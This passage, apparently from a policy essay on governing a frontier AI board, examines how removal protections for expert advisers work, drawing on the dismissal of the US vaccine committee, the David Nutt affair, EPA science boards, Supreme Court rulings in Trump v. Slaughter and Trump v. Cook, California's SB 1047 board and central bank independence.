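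The department's other reason, conflicts of interest, was weaker. CIDRAP's *Kennedy removes all ACIP members, eyes replacements* pointed out that the statement did not describe any conflicts among the sitting members. The share of ACIP members reporting a conflict had fallen from about 43% in 2000 to 5% in 2024. Some conflicts may go unreported, but a government worried about conflicts could have removed only the members who had them.

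Kennedy announced the first replacements two days later. Each had promised to demand "definitive safety and efficacy data" before making any new vaccine recommendation, according to his statement in Pharmacy Times' *Department of Health and Human Services Reconstitutes ACIP, Removing 17 Sitting Members*. Because these members had agreed to a new approach before their first meeting, Kennedy did not need to threaten them with dismissal to get it.

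The new committee soon changed ACIP's advice. A federal judge, Brian Murphy (2026), in his *Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs’ Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, describes three votes:

- In June 2025, members voted that makers of flu vaccine should stop using thimerosal, a preservative.
- In September, they stopped recommending COVID vaccination as routine and left the choice to patients and their doctors.
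- In December, they voted 8 to 3 to leave parents to decide individually whether to give babies the hepatitis B vaccine if the mother tests negative for the virus.

The CDC put all three into effect. Choosing every member doesn't guarantee unanimity, since three of Kennedy's appointees opposed the change in the December vote.

Kennedy also changed vaccine policy without the committee. In May 2025, two weeks before the dismissals, he told the CDC to stop recommending COVID vaccines for pregnant women and healthy children without consulting ACIP. In January 2026 health officials cut the number of routine childhood vaccinations from seventeen to eleven, again without asking the committee, even though by then he had chosen its members. He might have reached many of the same policies without dismissing anyone, by ignoring the old ACIP, but he would have had to do so over its public objections.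 Replacing the members let him avoid those objections.

The American Academy of Pediatrics and other medical groups had sued in July 2025 and later challenged the new appointments. In March 2026 Murphy found that the appointments probably broke a federal law requiring advisory committees to have a fair balance of members. Choosing ACIP members had traditionally taken about two years, with a wide call for candidates and a detailed review. Kennedy's process took less than four months, even on the most generous reading. Murphy found that at most six of the 15 members then serving had meaningful experience with vaccines. The government replied that all of them had advanced degrees and expertise from a range of fields, and Murphy accepted that many were experts in fields other than vaccines.

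The judge suspended 13 of the appointments, all the new committee's votes, and the January cut to the childhood vaccine schedule. The order did not reinstate any of the 17 people Kennedy had dismissed, because the suit concerned how he had chosen their replacements.

ACIP has hardly functioned since. The administration appealed only the suspension of the 13 appointments. It argues that the order has left the committee without a quorum, since a judge would probably have to clear any new members. The Justice Department warned in a brief that if a new pathogen appeared, officials would have to go to court before responding, according to Freedom 96.9's *Trump administration asks appeals court to let Kennedy pick vaccine panel members*.

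At the appeal hearing on 6 October 2026, Chief Judge David Barron said that Murphy's order did not explain why blocking the appointees was legally justified (Raymond, 2026, *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*). ACIP had not met since the March ruling and had cancelled two meetings. The court had still not ruled by 23 October, judging by the filings listed in Georgetown Law's *American Academy of Pediatrics et al. v. Kennedy et al*. So an appointing authority that could dismiss everyone in a day had no working committee sixteen months later. A legislature considering removal at will should count that gap as a drawback, although the way Kennedy filled the seats is partly to blame.

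By July 2025 the department had also closed 79 of its 268 advisory committees, and another 23 were inactive, according to *Expertise at Risk* (Rangan, 2025). Secure tenure would not have helped the experts on those committees.

### David Nutt and the UK drugs council

In Britain, the dismissal of one adviser started a dispute about what advisers may say in public. David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs, which ministers must consult before changing a drug's legal status. In January 2009 the government moved cannabis into a more serious legal category against the council's advice. In a lecture published that October, Nutt criticised the decision and argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. The home secretary, Alan Johnson, dismissed him within days. Johnson argued that a person could not both advise the government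 and campaign against its policy.

Five other members resigned within about two weeks, and two more left the following spring, so the government lost eight experts in all. A minister who dismisses a dissenter as a warning to others may also lose colleagues who value candour highly, along with their knowledge. Nutt went on to set up an independent committee on drugs, and his dismissal made him much better known. C was probably lower for him than it would have been for a younger scientist.

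In its 2010 *Principles of Scientific Advice to Government*, the government promised advisers academic freedom and freedom from political interference, and told them to respect its right to decide. Under the principles, neither side should act to undermine mutual trust, and a minister could cite that clause against an outspoken chair. Ministers kept their power to dismiss advisers. In 2011 Parliament dropped a rule that the council must include members from particular professions, such as medicine and pharmacy, which gave ministers more choice of replacements.

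The council does not seem to have become timid after Nutt's dismissal. In 2013 it advised against banning khat, a plant chewed as a stimulant, and the government banned it anyway. In 2023 it advised against bringing nitrous oxide under the main drugs law, and ministers overruled it again. The council may have softened its advice on other subjects, but the dismissal did not stop it from giving ministers advice they didn't want. Johnson had objected more to Nutt's public campaigning than to the council's formal reports, so members who kept to the reports may have seen little added risk in being blunt.

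### The Environmental Protection Agency's science boards

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has changed its scientific advisers with almost every recent change of party in the White House. In 2017, under Donald Trump's first administration, the agency declined to renew many members' terms and barred scientists who held EPA grants from serving, as AIP's *EPA Advisory Panel Changes Split Science Committee* reports. Members had traditionally served two consecutive three-year terms, according to SEJ's *EPA*, a digest of environmental news, but the agency effectively ended that custom. These changes were mostly not dismissals, and for-cause protection would not have saved anyone whose term had run out.

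The number of university researchers on the EPA's Science Advisory Board, which had 44 to 47 members, fell from 36 in January 2017 to 22 in March 2018, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program. On the Board of Scientific Counselors, it fell from 11 of 17 members to 3 of 15.

The effect was narrower across the agency as a whole. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, compared 18 EPA committees after January 2017 with the same committees after January 2009, when Barack Obama took office. It looked at how often they met, who their members were, where those members came from and how fast they turned over. Only four committees showed a notable change, defined as a difference of at least 20 percentage points. Those four included two of the most senior committees, so the count may understate the effect. More importantly, none of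 these figures measures the content of the advice.

Republicans in Congress thought the old boards were the unbalanced ones. Ralph Norman, a representative from South Carolina, complained that academics had once made up 80% of the Science Advisory Board, according to Courthouse News. That is a reasonable concern about a board whose advice affects farmers, factories and state governments. The case for barring grant-holders was weaker. Wendy Wagner, a legal scholar who has studied research on conflicts of interest, says in Scientific American's *Trump Officials Act to Tilt Federal Science Boards toward Industry* that no study has found that EPA grants systematically skew scientists' results. A federal court struck down the bar in 2020.

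Biden's EPA went further than Trump's had. In March 2021 its new head, Michael Regan, dismissed every member of the Science Advisory Board and of the Clean Air Scientific Advisory Committee, which advises on pollution limits, and invited them to reapply. He said he wanted to restore scientific integrity. In January 2025, days after Trump returned to office, the agency again dismissed everyone on both panels, to reverse what it called their politicisation under Biden.

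The clean air committee gives the clearest comparison of advice before and after a wholesale replacement. In 2019 its members, chaired by an industry consultant, disagreed about whether the annual limit on fine particles was strict enough, and the agency kept it at 12 micrograms per cubic metre. In 2022 the members Regan had chosen all agreed that the same limit was too weak, and most favoured a level between 8 and 10. The agency set it at 9 in 2024.

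New studies of air pollution had appeared in the meantime, so the new members may have been responding partly to better evidence. But new studies alone can't easily explain a change from open disagreement to unanimity within three years. It is much more likely that each administration chose experts who already leaned its way. In that case the change in advice would have come mainly from selection, and both groups could have believed everything they wrote.

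## When United States law allows protection from removal

Under United States law, whoever appoints an official can normally remove them. No statute prevented Kennedy from dismissing the vaccine committee or Regan from dismissing the EPA's science panels, so both were free to do so. Congress may make exceptions, but in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) the Supreme Court ended the most important one, which protected members of independent commissions. The ruling does not apply to state officials, so California can still give a board protection that Congress cannot.

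### Removal at will is the default

The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the power to appoint an official includes the power to remove them unless a statute provides otherwise. In *Ex parte Hennen* (1839), for example, the Supreme Court refused to reinstate a clerk whom a judge had replaced with a friend, even though the judge conceded that the clerk had done the job well. A legislature that leaves removal out of a statute therefore allows removal at will, perhaps without realizing it.

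A fixed term does not by itself protect an official from removal. Donald Trump appointed Roger Severino to a three-year term on the council of the Administrative Conference of the United States, which recommends improvements to the way federal agencies work. Joe Biden dismissed him soon after taking office. The statute set the term but did not mention removal. In *Severino v. Biden* (2023), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the term alone did not stop the President from ending the appointment early. The President could likewise dismiss members of a federal AI board who had three-year terms and no other protection.

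The history is more mixed than that ruling suggests. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting in *Slaughter*, cites research that people at the founding took a fixed term to rule out earlier dismissal. She also cites an 1820 law that gave many officials four-year terms "but" made them removable at pleasure, which she takes to suggest that the term alone would have protected them. Chief Justice John Roberts answers with James Madison's 1789 proposal for a comptroller who would serve a fixed term "unless sooner removed by the President". Drafters in both periods evidently spelled out what they wanted, and a drafter today should do the same.

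Courts have occasionally inferred protection from removal when a statute doesn't mention it. In *Wiener v. United States* (1958), the Supreme Court did so for members of the War Claims Commission, who did nothing except judge claims for compensation. Courts also long assumed that members of the Securities and Exchange Commission had protection, though Justice Neil Gorsuch notes in *Slaughter* that no statute gives it to them. Courts have much less reason to infer protection for a board that reviews technical rules than for one that acts like a court.

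### Protection for commissioners before 2026

A statute that protects an official from removal must also be constitutional. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down a law that required the Senate's consent before the President could dismiss a postmaster. Chief Justice William Howard Taft reasoned that the President is responsible for seeing that the laws are carried out, and so must be able to remove the officials who do that work.

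*Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935) limited the president's power to remove officials. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, although the law allowed removal only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Court ruled unanimously that Congress could protect the commissioners because their work was mainly "quasi-judicial and quasi-legislative". It also gave a practical reason that applies to any expert board: someone who serves at another person's pleasure "cannot be depended upon to maintain an attitude of independence" against that person's will.

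In *Morrison v. Olson* (1988), the Court upheld protection for an independent counsel, a prosecutor who investigated senior officials. The justices dropped the "quasi" labels and asked whether the protection interfered with the President's ability to do their job.

In *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Board* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of protection from removal. The accounting board sets standards for the firms that audit public companies, which makes it a closer parallel to a frontier AI board than most federal bodies. Its members were protected from removal by the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the Court assumed that the commissioners were themselves protected from removal by the President. The Court left the board and its powers in place. In *Seila Law v. Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2020), it struck down removal protection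 for the single director of an agency. It left *Humphrey's Executor* standing for commissions with several members, though it had already begun to describe that case very narrowly.

### What the Court decided in *Slaughter*

In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, the FTC's last two Democrats. He told them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, but did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, which considered themselves bound by *Humphrey's Executor*. On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her 6–3 and overruled what remained of that case.

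Roberts starts from Article II of the Constitution, which gives "the executive Power" to one President. The President cannot carry out the laws alone and so acts through subordinates. Roberts reasons that if those subordinates could use the President's power against the President's wishes, there would no longer be one executive, and voters would not know whom to blame. He finds support in the First Congress, which in 1789 set up the first departments with wording that assumed the President could remove their heads. On this view, removal is part of the executive power, so Congress cannot limit it, just as it cannot limit the power to pardon.

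The FTC was an easy case for the majority because it had three powers that the Court called executive:

- It writes rules with the force of law, for example on which business practices are unfair or deceptive.
- It investigates companies and decides cases against them in-house, and can order them to comply before any court has heard the case.
- It sues in federal court on behalf of the United States, where it won a judgment of $2.5 billion against Amazon in 2025.

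Roberts discussed each power separately and did not suggest that an agency needs all three. He wrote that an agency that "executes" a mandate from Congress against private parties exercises executive power. A board with only the first power would therefore probably fall under the ruling.

Slaughter's lawyers proposed a more lenient test, under which courts would accept any reasonable limit on removal. The majority replied that Congress could then take control of the Environmental Protection Agency or most of the Justice Department. The majority also doubted that independence produces neutral experts. Roberts argued that officials shielded from the President do not deliver "a promised land of technocratic governance" and often follow Congress instead. He cited an earlier judicial opinion and a law review article, not evidence about how commissions behave, so his claim is better read as a warning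 than as an empirical finding.

An invalid removal protection does not usually invalidate the rest of a statute. The majority noted that in earlier cases the Court had removed the invalid clause and left the agency intact. Congress could therefore give a board strong powers on the assumption that its members would be independent, and a court could later strike down their protection while leaving the board's powers in place. If legislators would rather have no board than one whose members the President can dismiss at will, they should say so in the statute.

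### What the Court left open

Part III-B of the opinion lists matters that the Court did not decide. Clarence Thomas joined all of the opinion except this part. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power and accepted that some offices created by Congress have no executive power, citing an older passage about bodies that only investigate and inform. It also left open possible exceptions for functions that the government has traditionally handled outside the executive branch. The Federal Reserve is its main example, and the Court upheld removal protection for the Reserve's governors the same day in *Trump v. Cook*. The opinion does not settle whether Congress may protect judges of specialist courts such as the Tax Court.

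Gorsuch agreed with the ruling but worried about its effects. Congress gave commissions broad powers to make rules and decide disputes, he wrote, possibly because it believed no President could control them. Those powers now belong in practice to the President. Congress could take them back, but a President would probably veto the bill, and Congress would then need a two-thirds majority in both houses to override the veto. Gorsuch wants the courts to limit how much lawmaking power Congress can hand over. A federal AI board with a vague mandate to prevent "unreasonable risk" could face that objection even if the President could remove its members at will.

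He also cited William Humphrey to question whether tenure protects expertise. Humphrey was a former congressman who had lost a Senate race, and his main qualifications for the FTC seem to have been party loyalty and ties to the lumber industry. This is a fair criticism of how Presidents choose commissioners, but a weaker one of for-cause protection, which only protects whoever has already been chosen.

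Sotomayor's dissent, which Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson joined, relies on the Constitution's silence about removal and on about 140 years of practice. Congress set up the Interstate Commerce Commission with protected members in 1887, and more than a dozen Presidents accepted similar commissions. In her view, the First Congress debated whether the Senate had to consent to removals but did not decide whether Congress could restrict the President's reasons for removing officials. She quotes Saikrishna Prakash, a legal scholar broadly sympathetic to presidential power, who reached the same conclusion in 2006. The majority cites later work by Prakash for its own account of 1789.

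The dissent seems stronger on that history, because a vote to keep the Senate out of removals is weak evidence about whether Congress can limit the grounds for removal. The majority is stronger on *Humphrey's Executor*, which depended on describing the FTC as having no executive power. Neither Slaughter nor the dissenters defended that description of the modern agency.

Sotomayor also shows how other safeguards depend on protection from removal. The FTC's statute allows no more than three of its five members to come from one party, but a President can get around that by dismissing the other party's members and leaving their seats empty. Despite staggered seven-year terms, the commission had only two members, both Republicans, when the Court ruled. Similarly, if a federal AI board had seats for different kinds of expert, a President who could not appoint a loyalist to the AI safety seat could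 still dismiss its holder and leave it empty.

### A federal version of California's board

Suppose Congress had created a Board of Frontier Models with the same powers as the board in SB 1047 and allowed its members to be removed only for misconduct. The board would not have investigated companies or taken them to court, but thresholds and audit rules could not have bound developers without its consent. The Supreme Court treats making such rules as an exercise of executive power.

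The board's lawyers could argue that an agency would write the rules and the board would only consent to them, but *Slaughter* makes that argument difficult. Roberts describes the early state governors, most of whom could act only with the consent of a council, and says that the framers knew this model and rejected it. A board that can stop a federal department from issuing a rule looks much like one of those councils.

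Calling the board an arm of Congress would not help. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a procedure that let one house of Congress overturn an executive decision without passing a law. Congressional leaders also could not fill four of the seats, because *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) bars them from appointing officials who hold significant executive authority. A federal board with this design would need another way to choose its nine members, and the President could probably dismiss all of them.

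### Inferior officers and staff

Slaughter was a principal officer, an officer with no superior except the President. The majority did not say whether its reasoning also covers inferior officers, who work under someone else's supervision. The main precedent for inferior officers is *United States v. Perkins* (1886). The Navy had discharged a cadet engineer to save money, although the law allowed discharge only after a finding of misconduct or a failed examination. The Court sided with the cadet and held that when Congress lets department heads appoint inferior officers, it may also restrict the removal of those officers.

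The case for keeping *Perkins* after *Slaughter* depends on supervision. Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth (2026), in *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter*, argue that a protected inferior officer does not weaken the President, because a superior whom the President can dismiss has final authority over the officer's decisions. The opposing argument is that a President who cannot have a subordinate removed does not fully control that subordinate, whatever their rank. Roberts quotes Madison on a "chain of dependence" that runs down to "the lowest officers", and the government did not deny at the hearing that its reasoning applied to inferior officers. In *Seila Law* the Court had already described the exception for inferior officers as covering only those with "limited duties and no policymaking or administrative authority", which is narrower than anything in *Perkins*.

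The first ruling on this point came within about a month of *Slaughter*. Mary Comans had been chief financial officer of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, where she supervised about 450 people and administered a budget of roughly $45 billion. The administration dismissed her in February 2025 and argued that the Constitution overrode her statutory protection. Judge Michael Nachmanoff rejected that argument in *Comans v. Executive Office of the President*, holding that *Perkins* was still good law and that protecting Comans did not impede the President's duties. He also doubted that she was an officer. Baker and colleagues think she probably was, because federal regulations gave her the authority to approve certain disaster costs, even though a superior could overrule her.

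The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals against dismissal, had taken the opposite view in March 2026. It threw out earlier decisions reinstating Megan Jackler and Brandon Jaroch, two immigration judges in management posts. The board held that both were inferior officers with significant authority to decide cases and make policy, and that the attorney general's constitutional power to remove them overrode the statute.

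In June the Federal Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed to have all its judges review that decision, according to Bloomberg Government's *Immigration Judges Get Full Federal Circuit Review of DOJ Firing* (2026). The court had not heard the case by mid-September, when Candela (2026), in *Career Civil Servants Are Being Fired for Any Reason or No Reason*, called it perhaps the most important for federal employees since 1883. In a brief supporting the two judges, members of Congress argue that *Slaughter* concerned principal officers and does not control the case, according to Senator Van Hollen's office's *Federal Workforce Caucus Co-Chairs File Amicus Brief Defending Civil Service Protections*. In early December a judge let another immigration judge's challenge go ahead, as Wagner reports in *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration’s Article II firing of immigration judge* (2026).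 That ruling means *Slaughter* has not ended such cases at the outset, though it does not mean the dismissal was unlawful.

The members of the board that ruled against Jackler and Jaroch have lost their own protection from removal. The day after *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court declined to review a ruling that upheld the dismissal of one of them, according to Law360's *Justices Won't Hear MSPB Case After Slaughter Decision*. An employee who claims to have been dismissed for political reasons may therefore have to argue the case before people whom the President can also dismiss.

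Under the supervision argument, Congress probably cannot give an AI board both protection from removal and a binding veto. If a cabinet secretary can overrule the members, they may count as inferior officers, and Congress may be able to protect them under *Perkins*, but the board then has no binding veto. If the secretary cannot overrule them, they are probably principal officers, and *Slaughter* applies.

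The board's technical staff are better protected. Ordinary career employees can lose their jobs only "for such cause as will promote the efficiency of the service", according to Lawfare. Baker and colleagues point out that if *Perkins* is overruled, an official's status will depend more on whether a statute or regulation gives that person decisions to make than on rank or the number of people supervised. A drafter can therefore reduce the risk by giving every formal decision to the board and none to its scientists. This would not protect staff completely. Gorsuch notes that a 2026 rule moved tens of thousands more federal posts into a category without the usual protections, because the government considers them policy-related.

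### Why states can choose differently

Article II concerns the President and does not govern how states organise their governments. In *Highland Farms Dairy v. Agnew* (1937), a case about Virginia's milk commission, the Supreme Court said that states can usually decide for themselves how to divide power among their own bodies. Governors therefore have whatever removal power their state's constitution and laws give them.

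California's constitution vests "supreme executive power" in the governor, but voters also elect an attorney general, a treasurer and other executive officials who do not answer to the governor, so it is hard to argue that the constitution requires one person to control everyone who carries out the law. California's default rule of removal at will covers only offices without a fixed term, so a fixed term alone probably gives more protection there than under federal law. Listing the grounds for removal would still be safer than leaving a court to infer protection from a fixed term.

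The harder question in California is how much control legislators may keep over people who carry out the law. The leading case began with the Marine Forests Society's attempt to grow a "marine forest" off Newport Beach on used tyres and plastic jugs. The California Coastal Commission, which controls development along the coast, tried to stop the project, and the society replied that the commission itself was unconstitutional.

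The commission had twelve voting members. The governor, the Speaker of the Assembly and the Senate Rules Committee each appointed four and could dismiss them at any time. Legislative leaders could therefore remove eight of the twelve. In December 2002 a state appeals court held that this gave the Legislature too much control over an executive body. Within about two months, legislators changed the statute to give their leaders' appointees fixed four-year terms. The governor kept the power to dismiss the other four at any time.

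In *Marine Forests Society v. California Coastal Commission* (2005), the California Supreme Court upheld the amended law. It found nothing in the state constitution that stops the Legislature from appointing executive officials, even a majority of a commission. The court asked whether the arrangement, viewed realistically, would defeat or materially impair the executive branch's work. The fixed terms counted in the law's favour because leaders could no longer threaten to dismiss the commissioners they had chosen to control their votes. The court did not decide whether the old at-will arrangement had been valid.

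### The four legislative appointees on the SB 1047 board

SB 1047 would have let legislative leaders dismiss their four appointees at will, a power that California's legislators had given up for their Coastal Commission appointees. The four would have voted on whether an executive agency's regulations took effect.

A developer challenging a new audit rule would probably have failed if it had argued that legislative leaders' appointments to the frontier board let legislators interfere with the executive. Those leaders had chosen two-thirds of the Coastal Commission but would have chosen only four of the frontier board's nine members, and the governor's five appointees could have outvoted them. The governor also controlled the agency that wrote the rules, so it is difficult to see how the minority would have materially impaired the governor's work.

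The challenge would still have had some chance, because the legislature's four appointees needed only one of the governor's to join them to block a rule. A Speaker could have told two academics how to vote on a compute threshold and replaced them if they refused, even though the bill forbade the academics to take instructions. The court in *Marine Forests* never ruled on at-will removal by legislative leaders, so nobody can be sure how it would have treated a board like this.

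The drafters could have avoided the problem by copying the Coastal Commission's four-year terms. This would have protected the two academics and the Rules Committee's two appointees without affecting the governor's power over the other five. Neither *Marine Forests* nor *Slaughter* would have prevented the drafters from protecting those five as well, but it would have been politically difficult because the governor would have had to sign a bill reducing the governor's own power.

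### Deciding powers before tenure

A federal drafter has to settle what a board will do before deciding how far to protect its members from removal. If the board makes or approves binding rules, decides cases against companies or takes them to court, courts will probably not uphold a for-cause removal clause. If it only studies and advises, Congress has a good argument that it may protect the members because they exercise no executive power. Calling a board "advisory" will not be enough if its advice has legal force. In *Kennedy v. Braidwood* (2025), for example, the Court treated members of a health panel as officers because insurers had to cover the services they recommended.

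In a state like California, the board's powers matter less to whether the law can limit the governor's power to remove members, and legislators can give members of a board with approval power fixed terms and list the grounds for removing them. The board's powers matter more if legislative leaders want to dismiss members themselves, because a court is more likely to object when those members can block an executive agency. In either system, the statute itself must provide the protection and state clearly who may remove a member and on what grounds.

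## Central banks: protection from removal in practice

Central banks provide the longest record of what happens when governments make experts hard to dismiss. Their decisions on interest rates affect almost every voter, yet the law in many countries stops a president or minister from removing the central bank's governor over a disagreement. In the United States, the Supreme Court upheld this protection for the Federal Reserve and ended it for the Federal Trade Commission on the same day.

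### How Federal Reserve governors hold office

The Federal Reserve's board has seven governors, whom the President appoints with the Senate's consent. Their 14-year terms are staggered so that one ends every two years. A President who waits for terms to end needs about seven years in office to fill a majority of the seats. Governors often leave early, which speeds this up. Lisa Cook, for example, joined the board in 2022 to serve the last two years of a term Janet Yellen had left unfinished, and then received a full term ending in 2038 (Supreme Court, *Trump v. Cook*, 2026).

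The President may remove a governor only "for cause", which the statute does not define. The Court notes that without those words, the 14-year term would be "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor".

The governors hold seven of the twelve votes on the committee that sets interest rates. The other five belong to presidents of the regional Federal Reserve Banks, whom the President does not appoint. If the President could dismiss governors at will, he could choose a majority of the committee.

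### Why governments gave up control of interest rates

Cutting interest rates usually raises spending and employment within months, while much of the resulting inflation comes later, so a government facing an election has a reason to want the cut. William Nordhaus set out this argument in *The Political Business Cycle* (1975). Richard Nixon had pressed the Federal Reserve's chair, Arthur Burns, for looser monetary policy before winning re-election in 1972.

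Robert Barro and David Gordon showed in 1983 that a government can do harm this way even if it cares about inflation and the public sees through it. In a simple version of their model, the government's loss is

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

Here π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected when they agreed their wages, and b is what the government gains from each percentage point of surprise inflation. Surprise inflation makes labour cheaper than employers had planned for, so they hire more. Whatever people expect, another point of inflation harms the government by π and benefits it by b, so it will choose π = b. But people can work this out, so they expect inflation of b and are not surprised. If b is 4, the country has 4% inflation and no extra hiring.

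A promise of zero inflation would not help, because the government would want to break it as soon as people believed it. In 1985 Kenneth Rogoff proposed giving the decision to someone who dislikes inflation more than the government does. If that person gives inflation four times the weight the government does, they choose 1% instead of 4%. This works only if the government cannot dismiss them once wages are set. If it can, people will expect 4% again, however strict the central banker is. Rogoff also pointed out that such a person will do too little about unemployment when the economy suffers a shock.

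### The attempt to remove Lisa Cook

In August 2025, Donald Trump became the first President in the Federal Reserve's 111 years to try to dismiss a governor, Lisa Cook. On 20 August, William Pulte, the head of the federal housing finance regulator, published a letter accusing her of mortgage fraud. He alleged that in 2021, before she joined the board, she had claimed two homes at once as her main residence to get better loan terms. Less than half an hour later, Trump posted that she "must resign, now!!!" On 25 August, he wrote to her that he was removing her for cause. Cook denies the allegation and calls it a pretext for removing her over interest rates, which Trump wants lower.

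A district judge ordered that she stay in office while she sued, and the government asked the Supreme Court to suspend that order. The Court refused 5–4 on 29 June 2026. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote the opinion, joined by Brett Kavanaugh and the three liberal justices.

The government argued that courts could not review the President's view of what counts as cause. Roberts replied that Congress could have written a law that said so but had not. The government also argued that any concern about a governor's conduct, ability, fitness or competence counted as cause. Cook wanted a much narrower definition, limited to poor performance in office and ineligibility for the post. The Court rejected both definitions and set a "substantial threshold", which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. A court should ask whether the reason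 shows unfitness or is a way to get a "more congenial" replacement.

Roberts also rejected the claim that a court could award only back pay, perhaps years later. If he had accepted it, a President could have kept a governor out of office throughout the lawsuit, whatever the reason for the dismissal.

The Court ruled against the government on procedural grounds. Before removing Cook, Trump had to give her some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline. A written exchange could be enough. The Court did not decide whether she had committed fraud, or whether fraud before taking office would be sufficient cause. The mortgage documents were not in the record. The Court added that Trump could try again if he followed the proper steps.

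The opinion explains clearly how removal power can affect advice. Roberts wrote that if any past misstep could serve as a pretext for dismissal, a governor would know it, and this "would surely weigh on him as he decided what to say". That is hard to reconcile with Roberts's doubts in *Slaughter* about the neutrality of protected experts, which Clarence Thomas quoted against him in dissent in *Cook*.

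### The First and Second Banks

Roberts used history to explain why Congress may protect Federal Reserve governors but not trade commissioners. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791, and private stockholders chose its directors. Alexander Hamilton, who proposed the bank, feared that even a suspicion of political control would ruin its credit. The Second Bank, chartered in 1816, had 25 directors, and the President could appoint and remove only five of them. Andrew Jackson vetoed its renewal in 1832, and the country went without a central bank until 1913, through five financial panics. The majority sees the Federal Reserve as an heir to the two early banks, built on the same principle that politicians should not interfere with monetary policy.

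Thomas answers that those banks had no government power. They did not officially set monetary policy, regulate other banks or lend to them in a crisis. The Federal Reserve's founders looked to Europe instead, and its chief architect, Paul Warburg, admired the German Reichsbank. Roberts accepts that the Federal Reserve is more powerful than the early banks, but sees no reason why a central bank must stay as it was in 1791.

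Amy Coney Barrett's objection is more awkward for the majority because, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, she had joined Roberts's opinion in *Slaughter*. Under that opinion's categorical rule, the Federal Reserve would have to answer to the President because it regulates private banks. "How can history support both a categorical rule and a carveout?" she asked. She also asked whether all of the Fed's existing powers are close enough to monetary policy to qualify for the carveout, and whether history might justify other exceptions. The government had not challenged the constitutionality of the removal protection, so neither side had briefed the question, and Barrett thought the Court should have left it alone.

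The majority doesn't really answer her. Kavanaugh comes closest in a separate opinion, which relies on long practice and on the turmoil that uncertainty about the Federal Reserve could cause in the world economy. That may be a good reason for an exception, but few other agencies could use it. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) interprets the decision as holding the protection constitutional. The law firm Jones Day (2026) calls the surviving restriction "narrow" and says important questions remain about how much executive power the Federal Reserve may use.

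### The second attempt

Three weeks after the ruling, both sides asked the appeals court to send the case back to the trial judge, according to Raw Story's *Trump abandons appeal after Supreme Court smackdown* (2026). In August 2026 Trump notified Cook that he was again considering her removal. *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve’s Lisa Cook* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that on 9 October he set up a "committee of inquiry" to investigate the mortgage allegations. Roberts's opinion mentions a committee of the same name, which President William Howard Taft convened before dismissing two customs officials, as an example of more process than the law requires.

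The committee's members are Kevin Hassett, Trump's chief economic adviser; Andrea Lucas, his choice to lead the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission; and Keith Sonderling, his choice for labor secretary. They first summoned Cook for early November, then moved the hearing to 14 December. Both sides asked the judge to pause the lawsuit until after that date, according to Raw Story's *Trump sics ‘committee of inquiry’ on Lisa Cook* (2026).

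On 17 November Cook declined to attend. ABC News' *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing* (2026) reports that her lawyer called the panel a façade for "a predetermined decision". The committee had already warned that it might hold her absence against her. Declining was risky because she had won at the Supreme Court on the ground that she had been given no chance to respond. But if Trump dismisses her again, she can still argue in court that he lacks sufficient cause.

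Cook was still a governor almost fifteen months after Trump's first letter. For-cause protection let her keep her seat and her vote while the courts examined Trump's reasons for trying to remove her. The 17 vaccine advisers whom Kennedy dismissed had no such protection and lost their seats in a day. But keeping her seat also committed Cook to a long lawsuit against the government. A part-time member of an AI board, with a university job to return to, might well decide that the seat was not worth it.

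### The governor of Latvia's central bank

A European court has gone further and examined whether there was any evidence for removing a governor. Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of the Bank of Latvia, also sat on the council that sets interest rates for the euro area. In February 2018 Latvia's anti-corruption office arrested him on suspicion of taking a bribe connected with a private bank. It then barred him from his duties while it investigated.

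Under the statute of the European Central Bank, a national governor must have a term of at least five years. A government may remove a governor only if they no longer meet the conditions for the job or have been "guilty of serious misconduct". The governor or the European Central Bank can challenge a removal directly at the EU's Court of Justice. Both did so in the case of Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank. Latvia replied that it had only suspended him, so the rule on removal did not apply.

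The court rejected this in *Rimšēvičs v Latvia* (2019). It reasoned that a state that could suspend a governor whenever it liked would not need to dismiss one, so a ban on working counted as removal. The judges left the question of his criminal guilt to Latvia's courts, but said the EU court had to check for sufficient indications of serious misconduct. None of the documents Latvia had sent contained such evidence, so the court annulled the ban, a year after it began. The EU court very rarely annuls a national decision itself.

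In 2023 a Latvian trial court convicted Rimšēvičs of bribery and sentenced him to prison. Judicial review had therefore returned to office a man whom a court later found corrupt. This is a real drawback of for-cause protection, though Latvia could probably have avoided it by showing the judges its evidence. The case also shows that if a law on an AI board restricts dismissal but not suspension, a government can remove a troublesome member by opening an investigation and never finishing it.

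### Legal independence and actual turnover

*Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes* (1992), by Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti, is the best-known comparison of legal protection with what governments do in practice. They scored the central bank laws of 72 countries from 1950 to 1989 on a scale from 0 to 1. On dismissal, for example, a law scored 0 if it let the executive remove the governor without conditions and 0.83 if it allowed removal only for reasons unrelated to policy. They also counted how often each country changed its governor.

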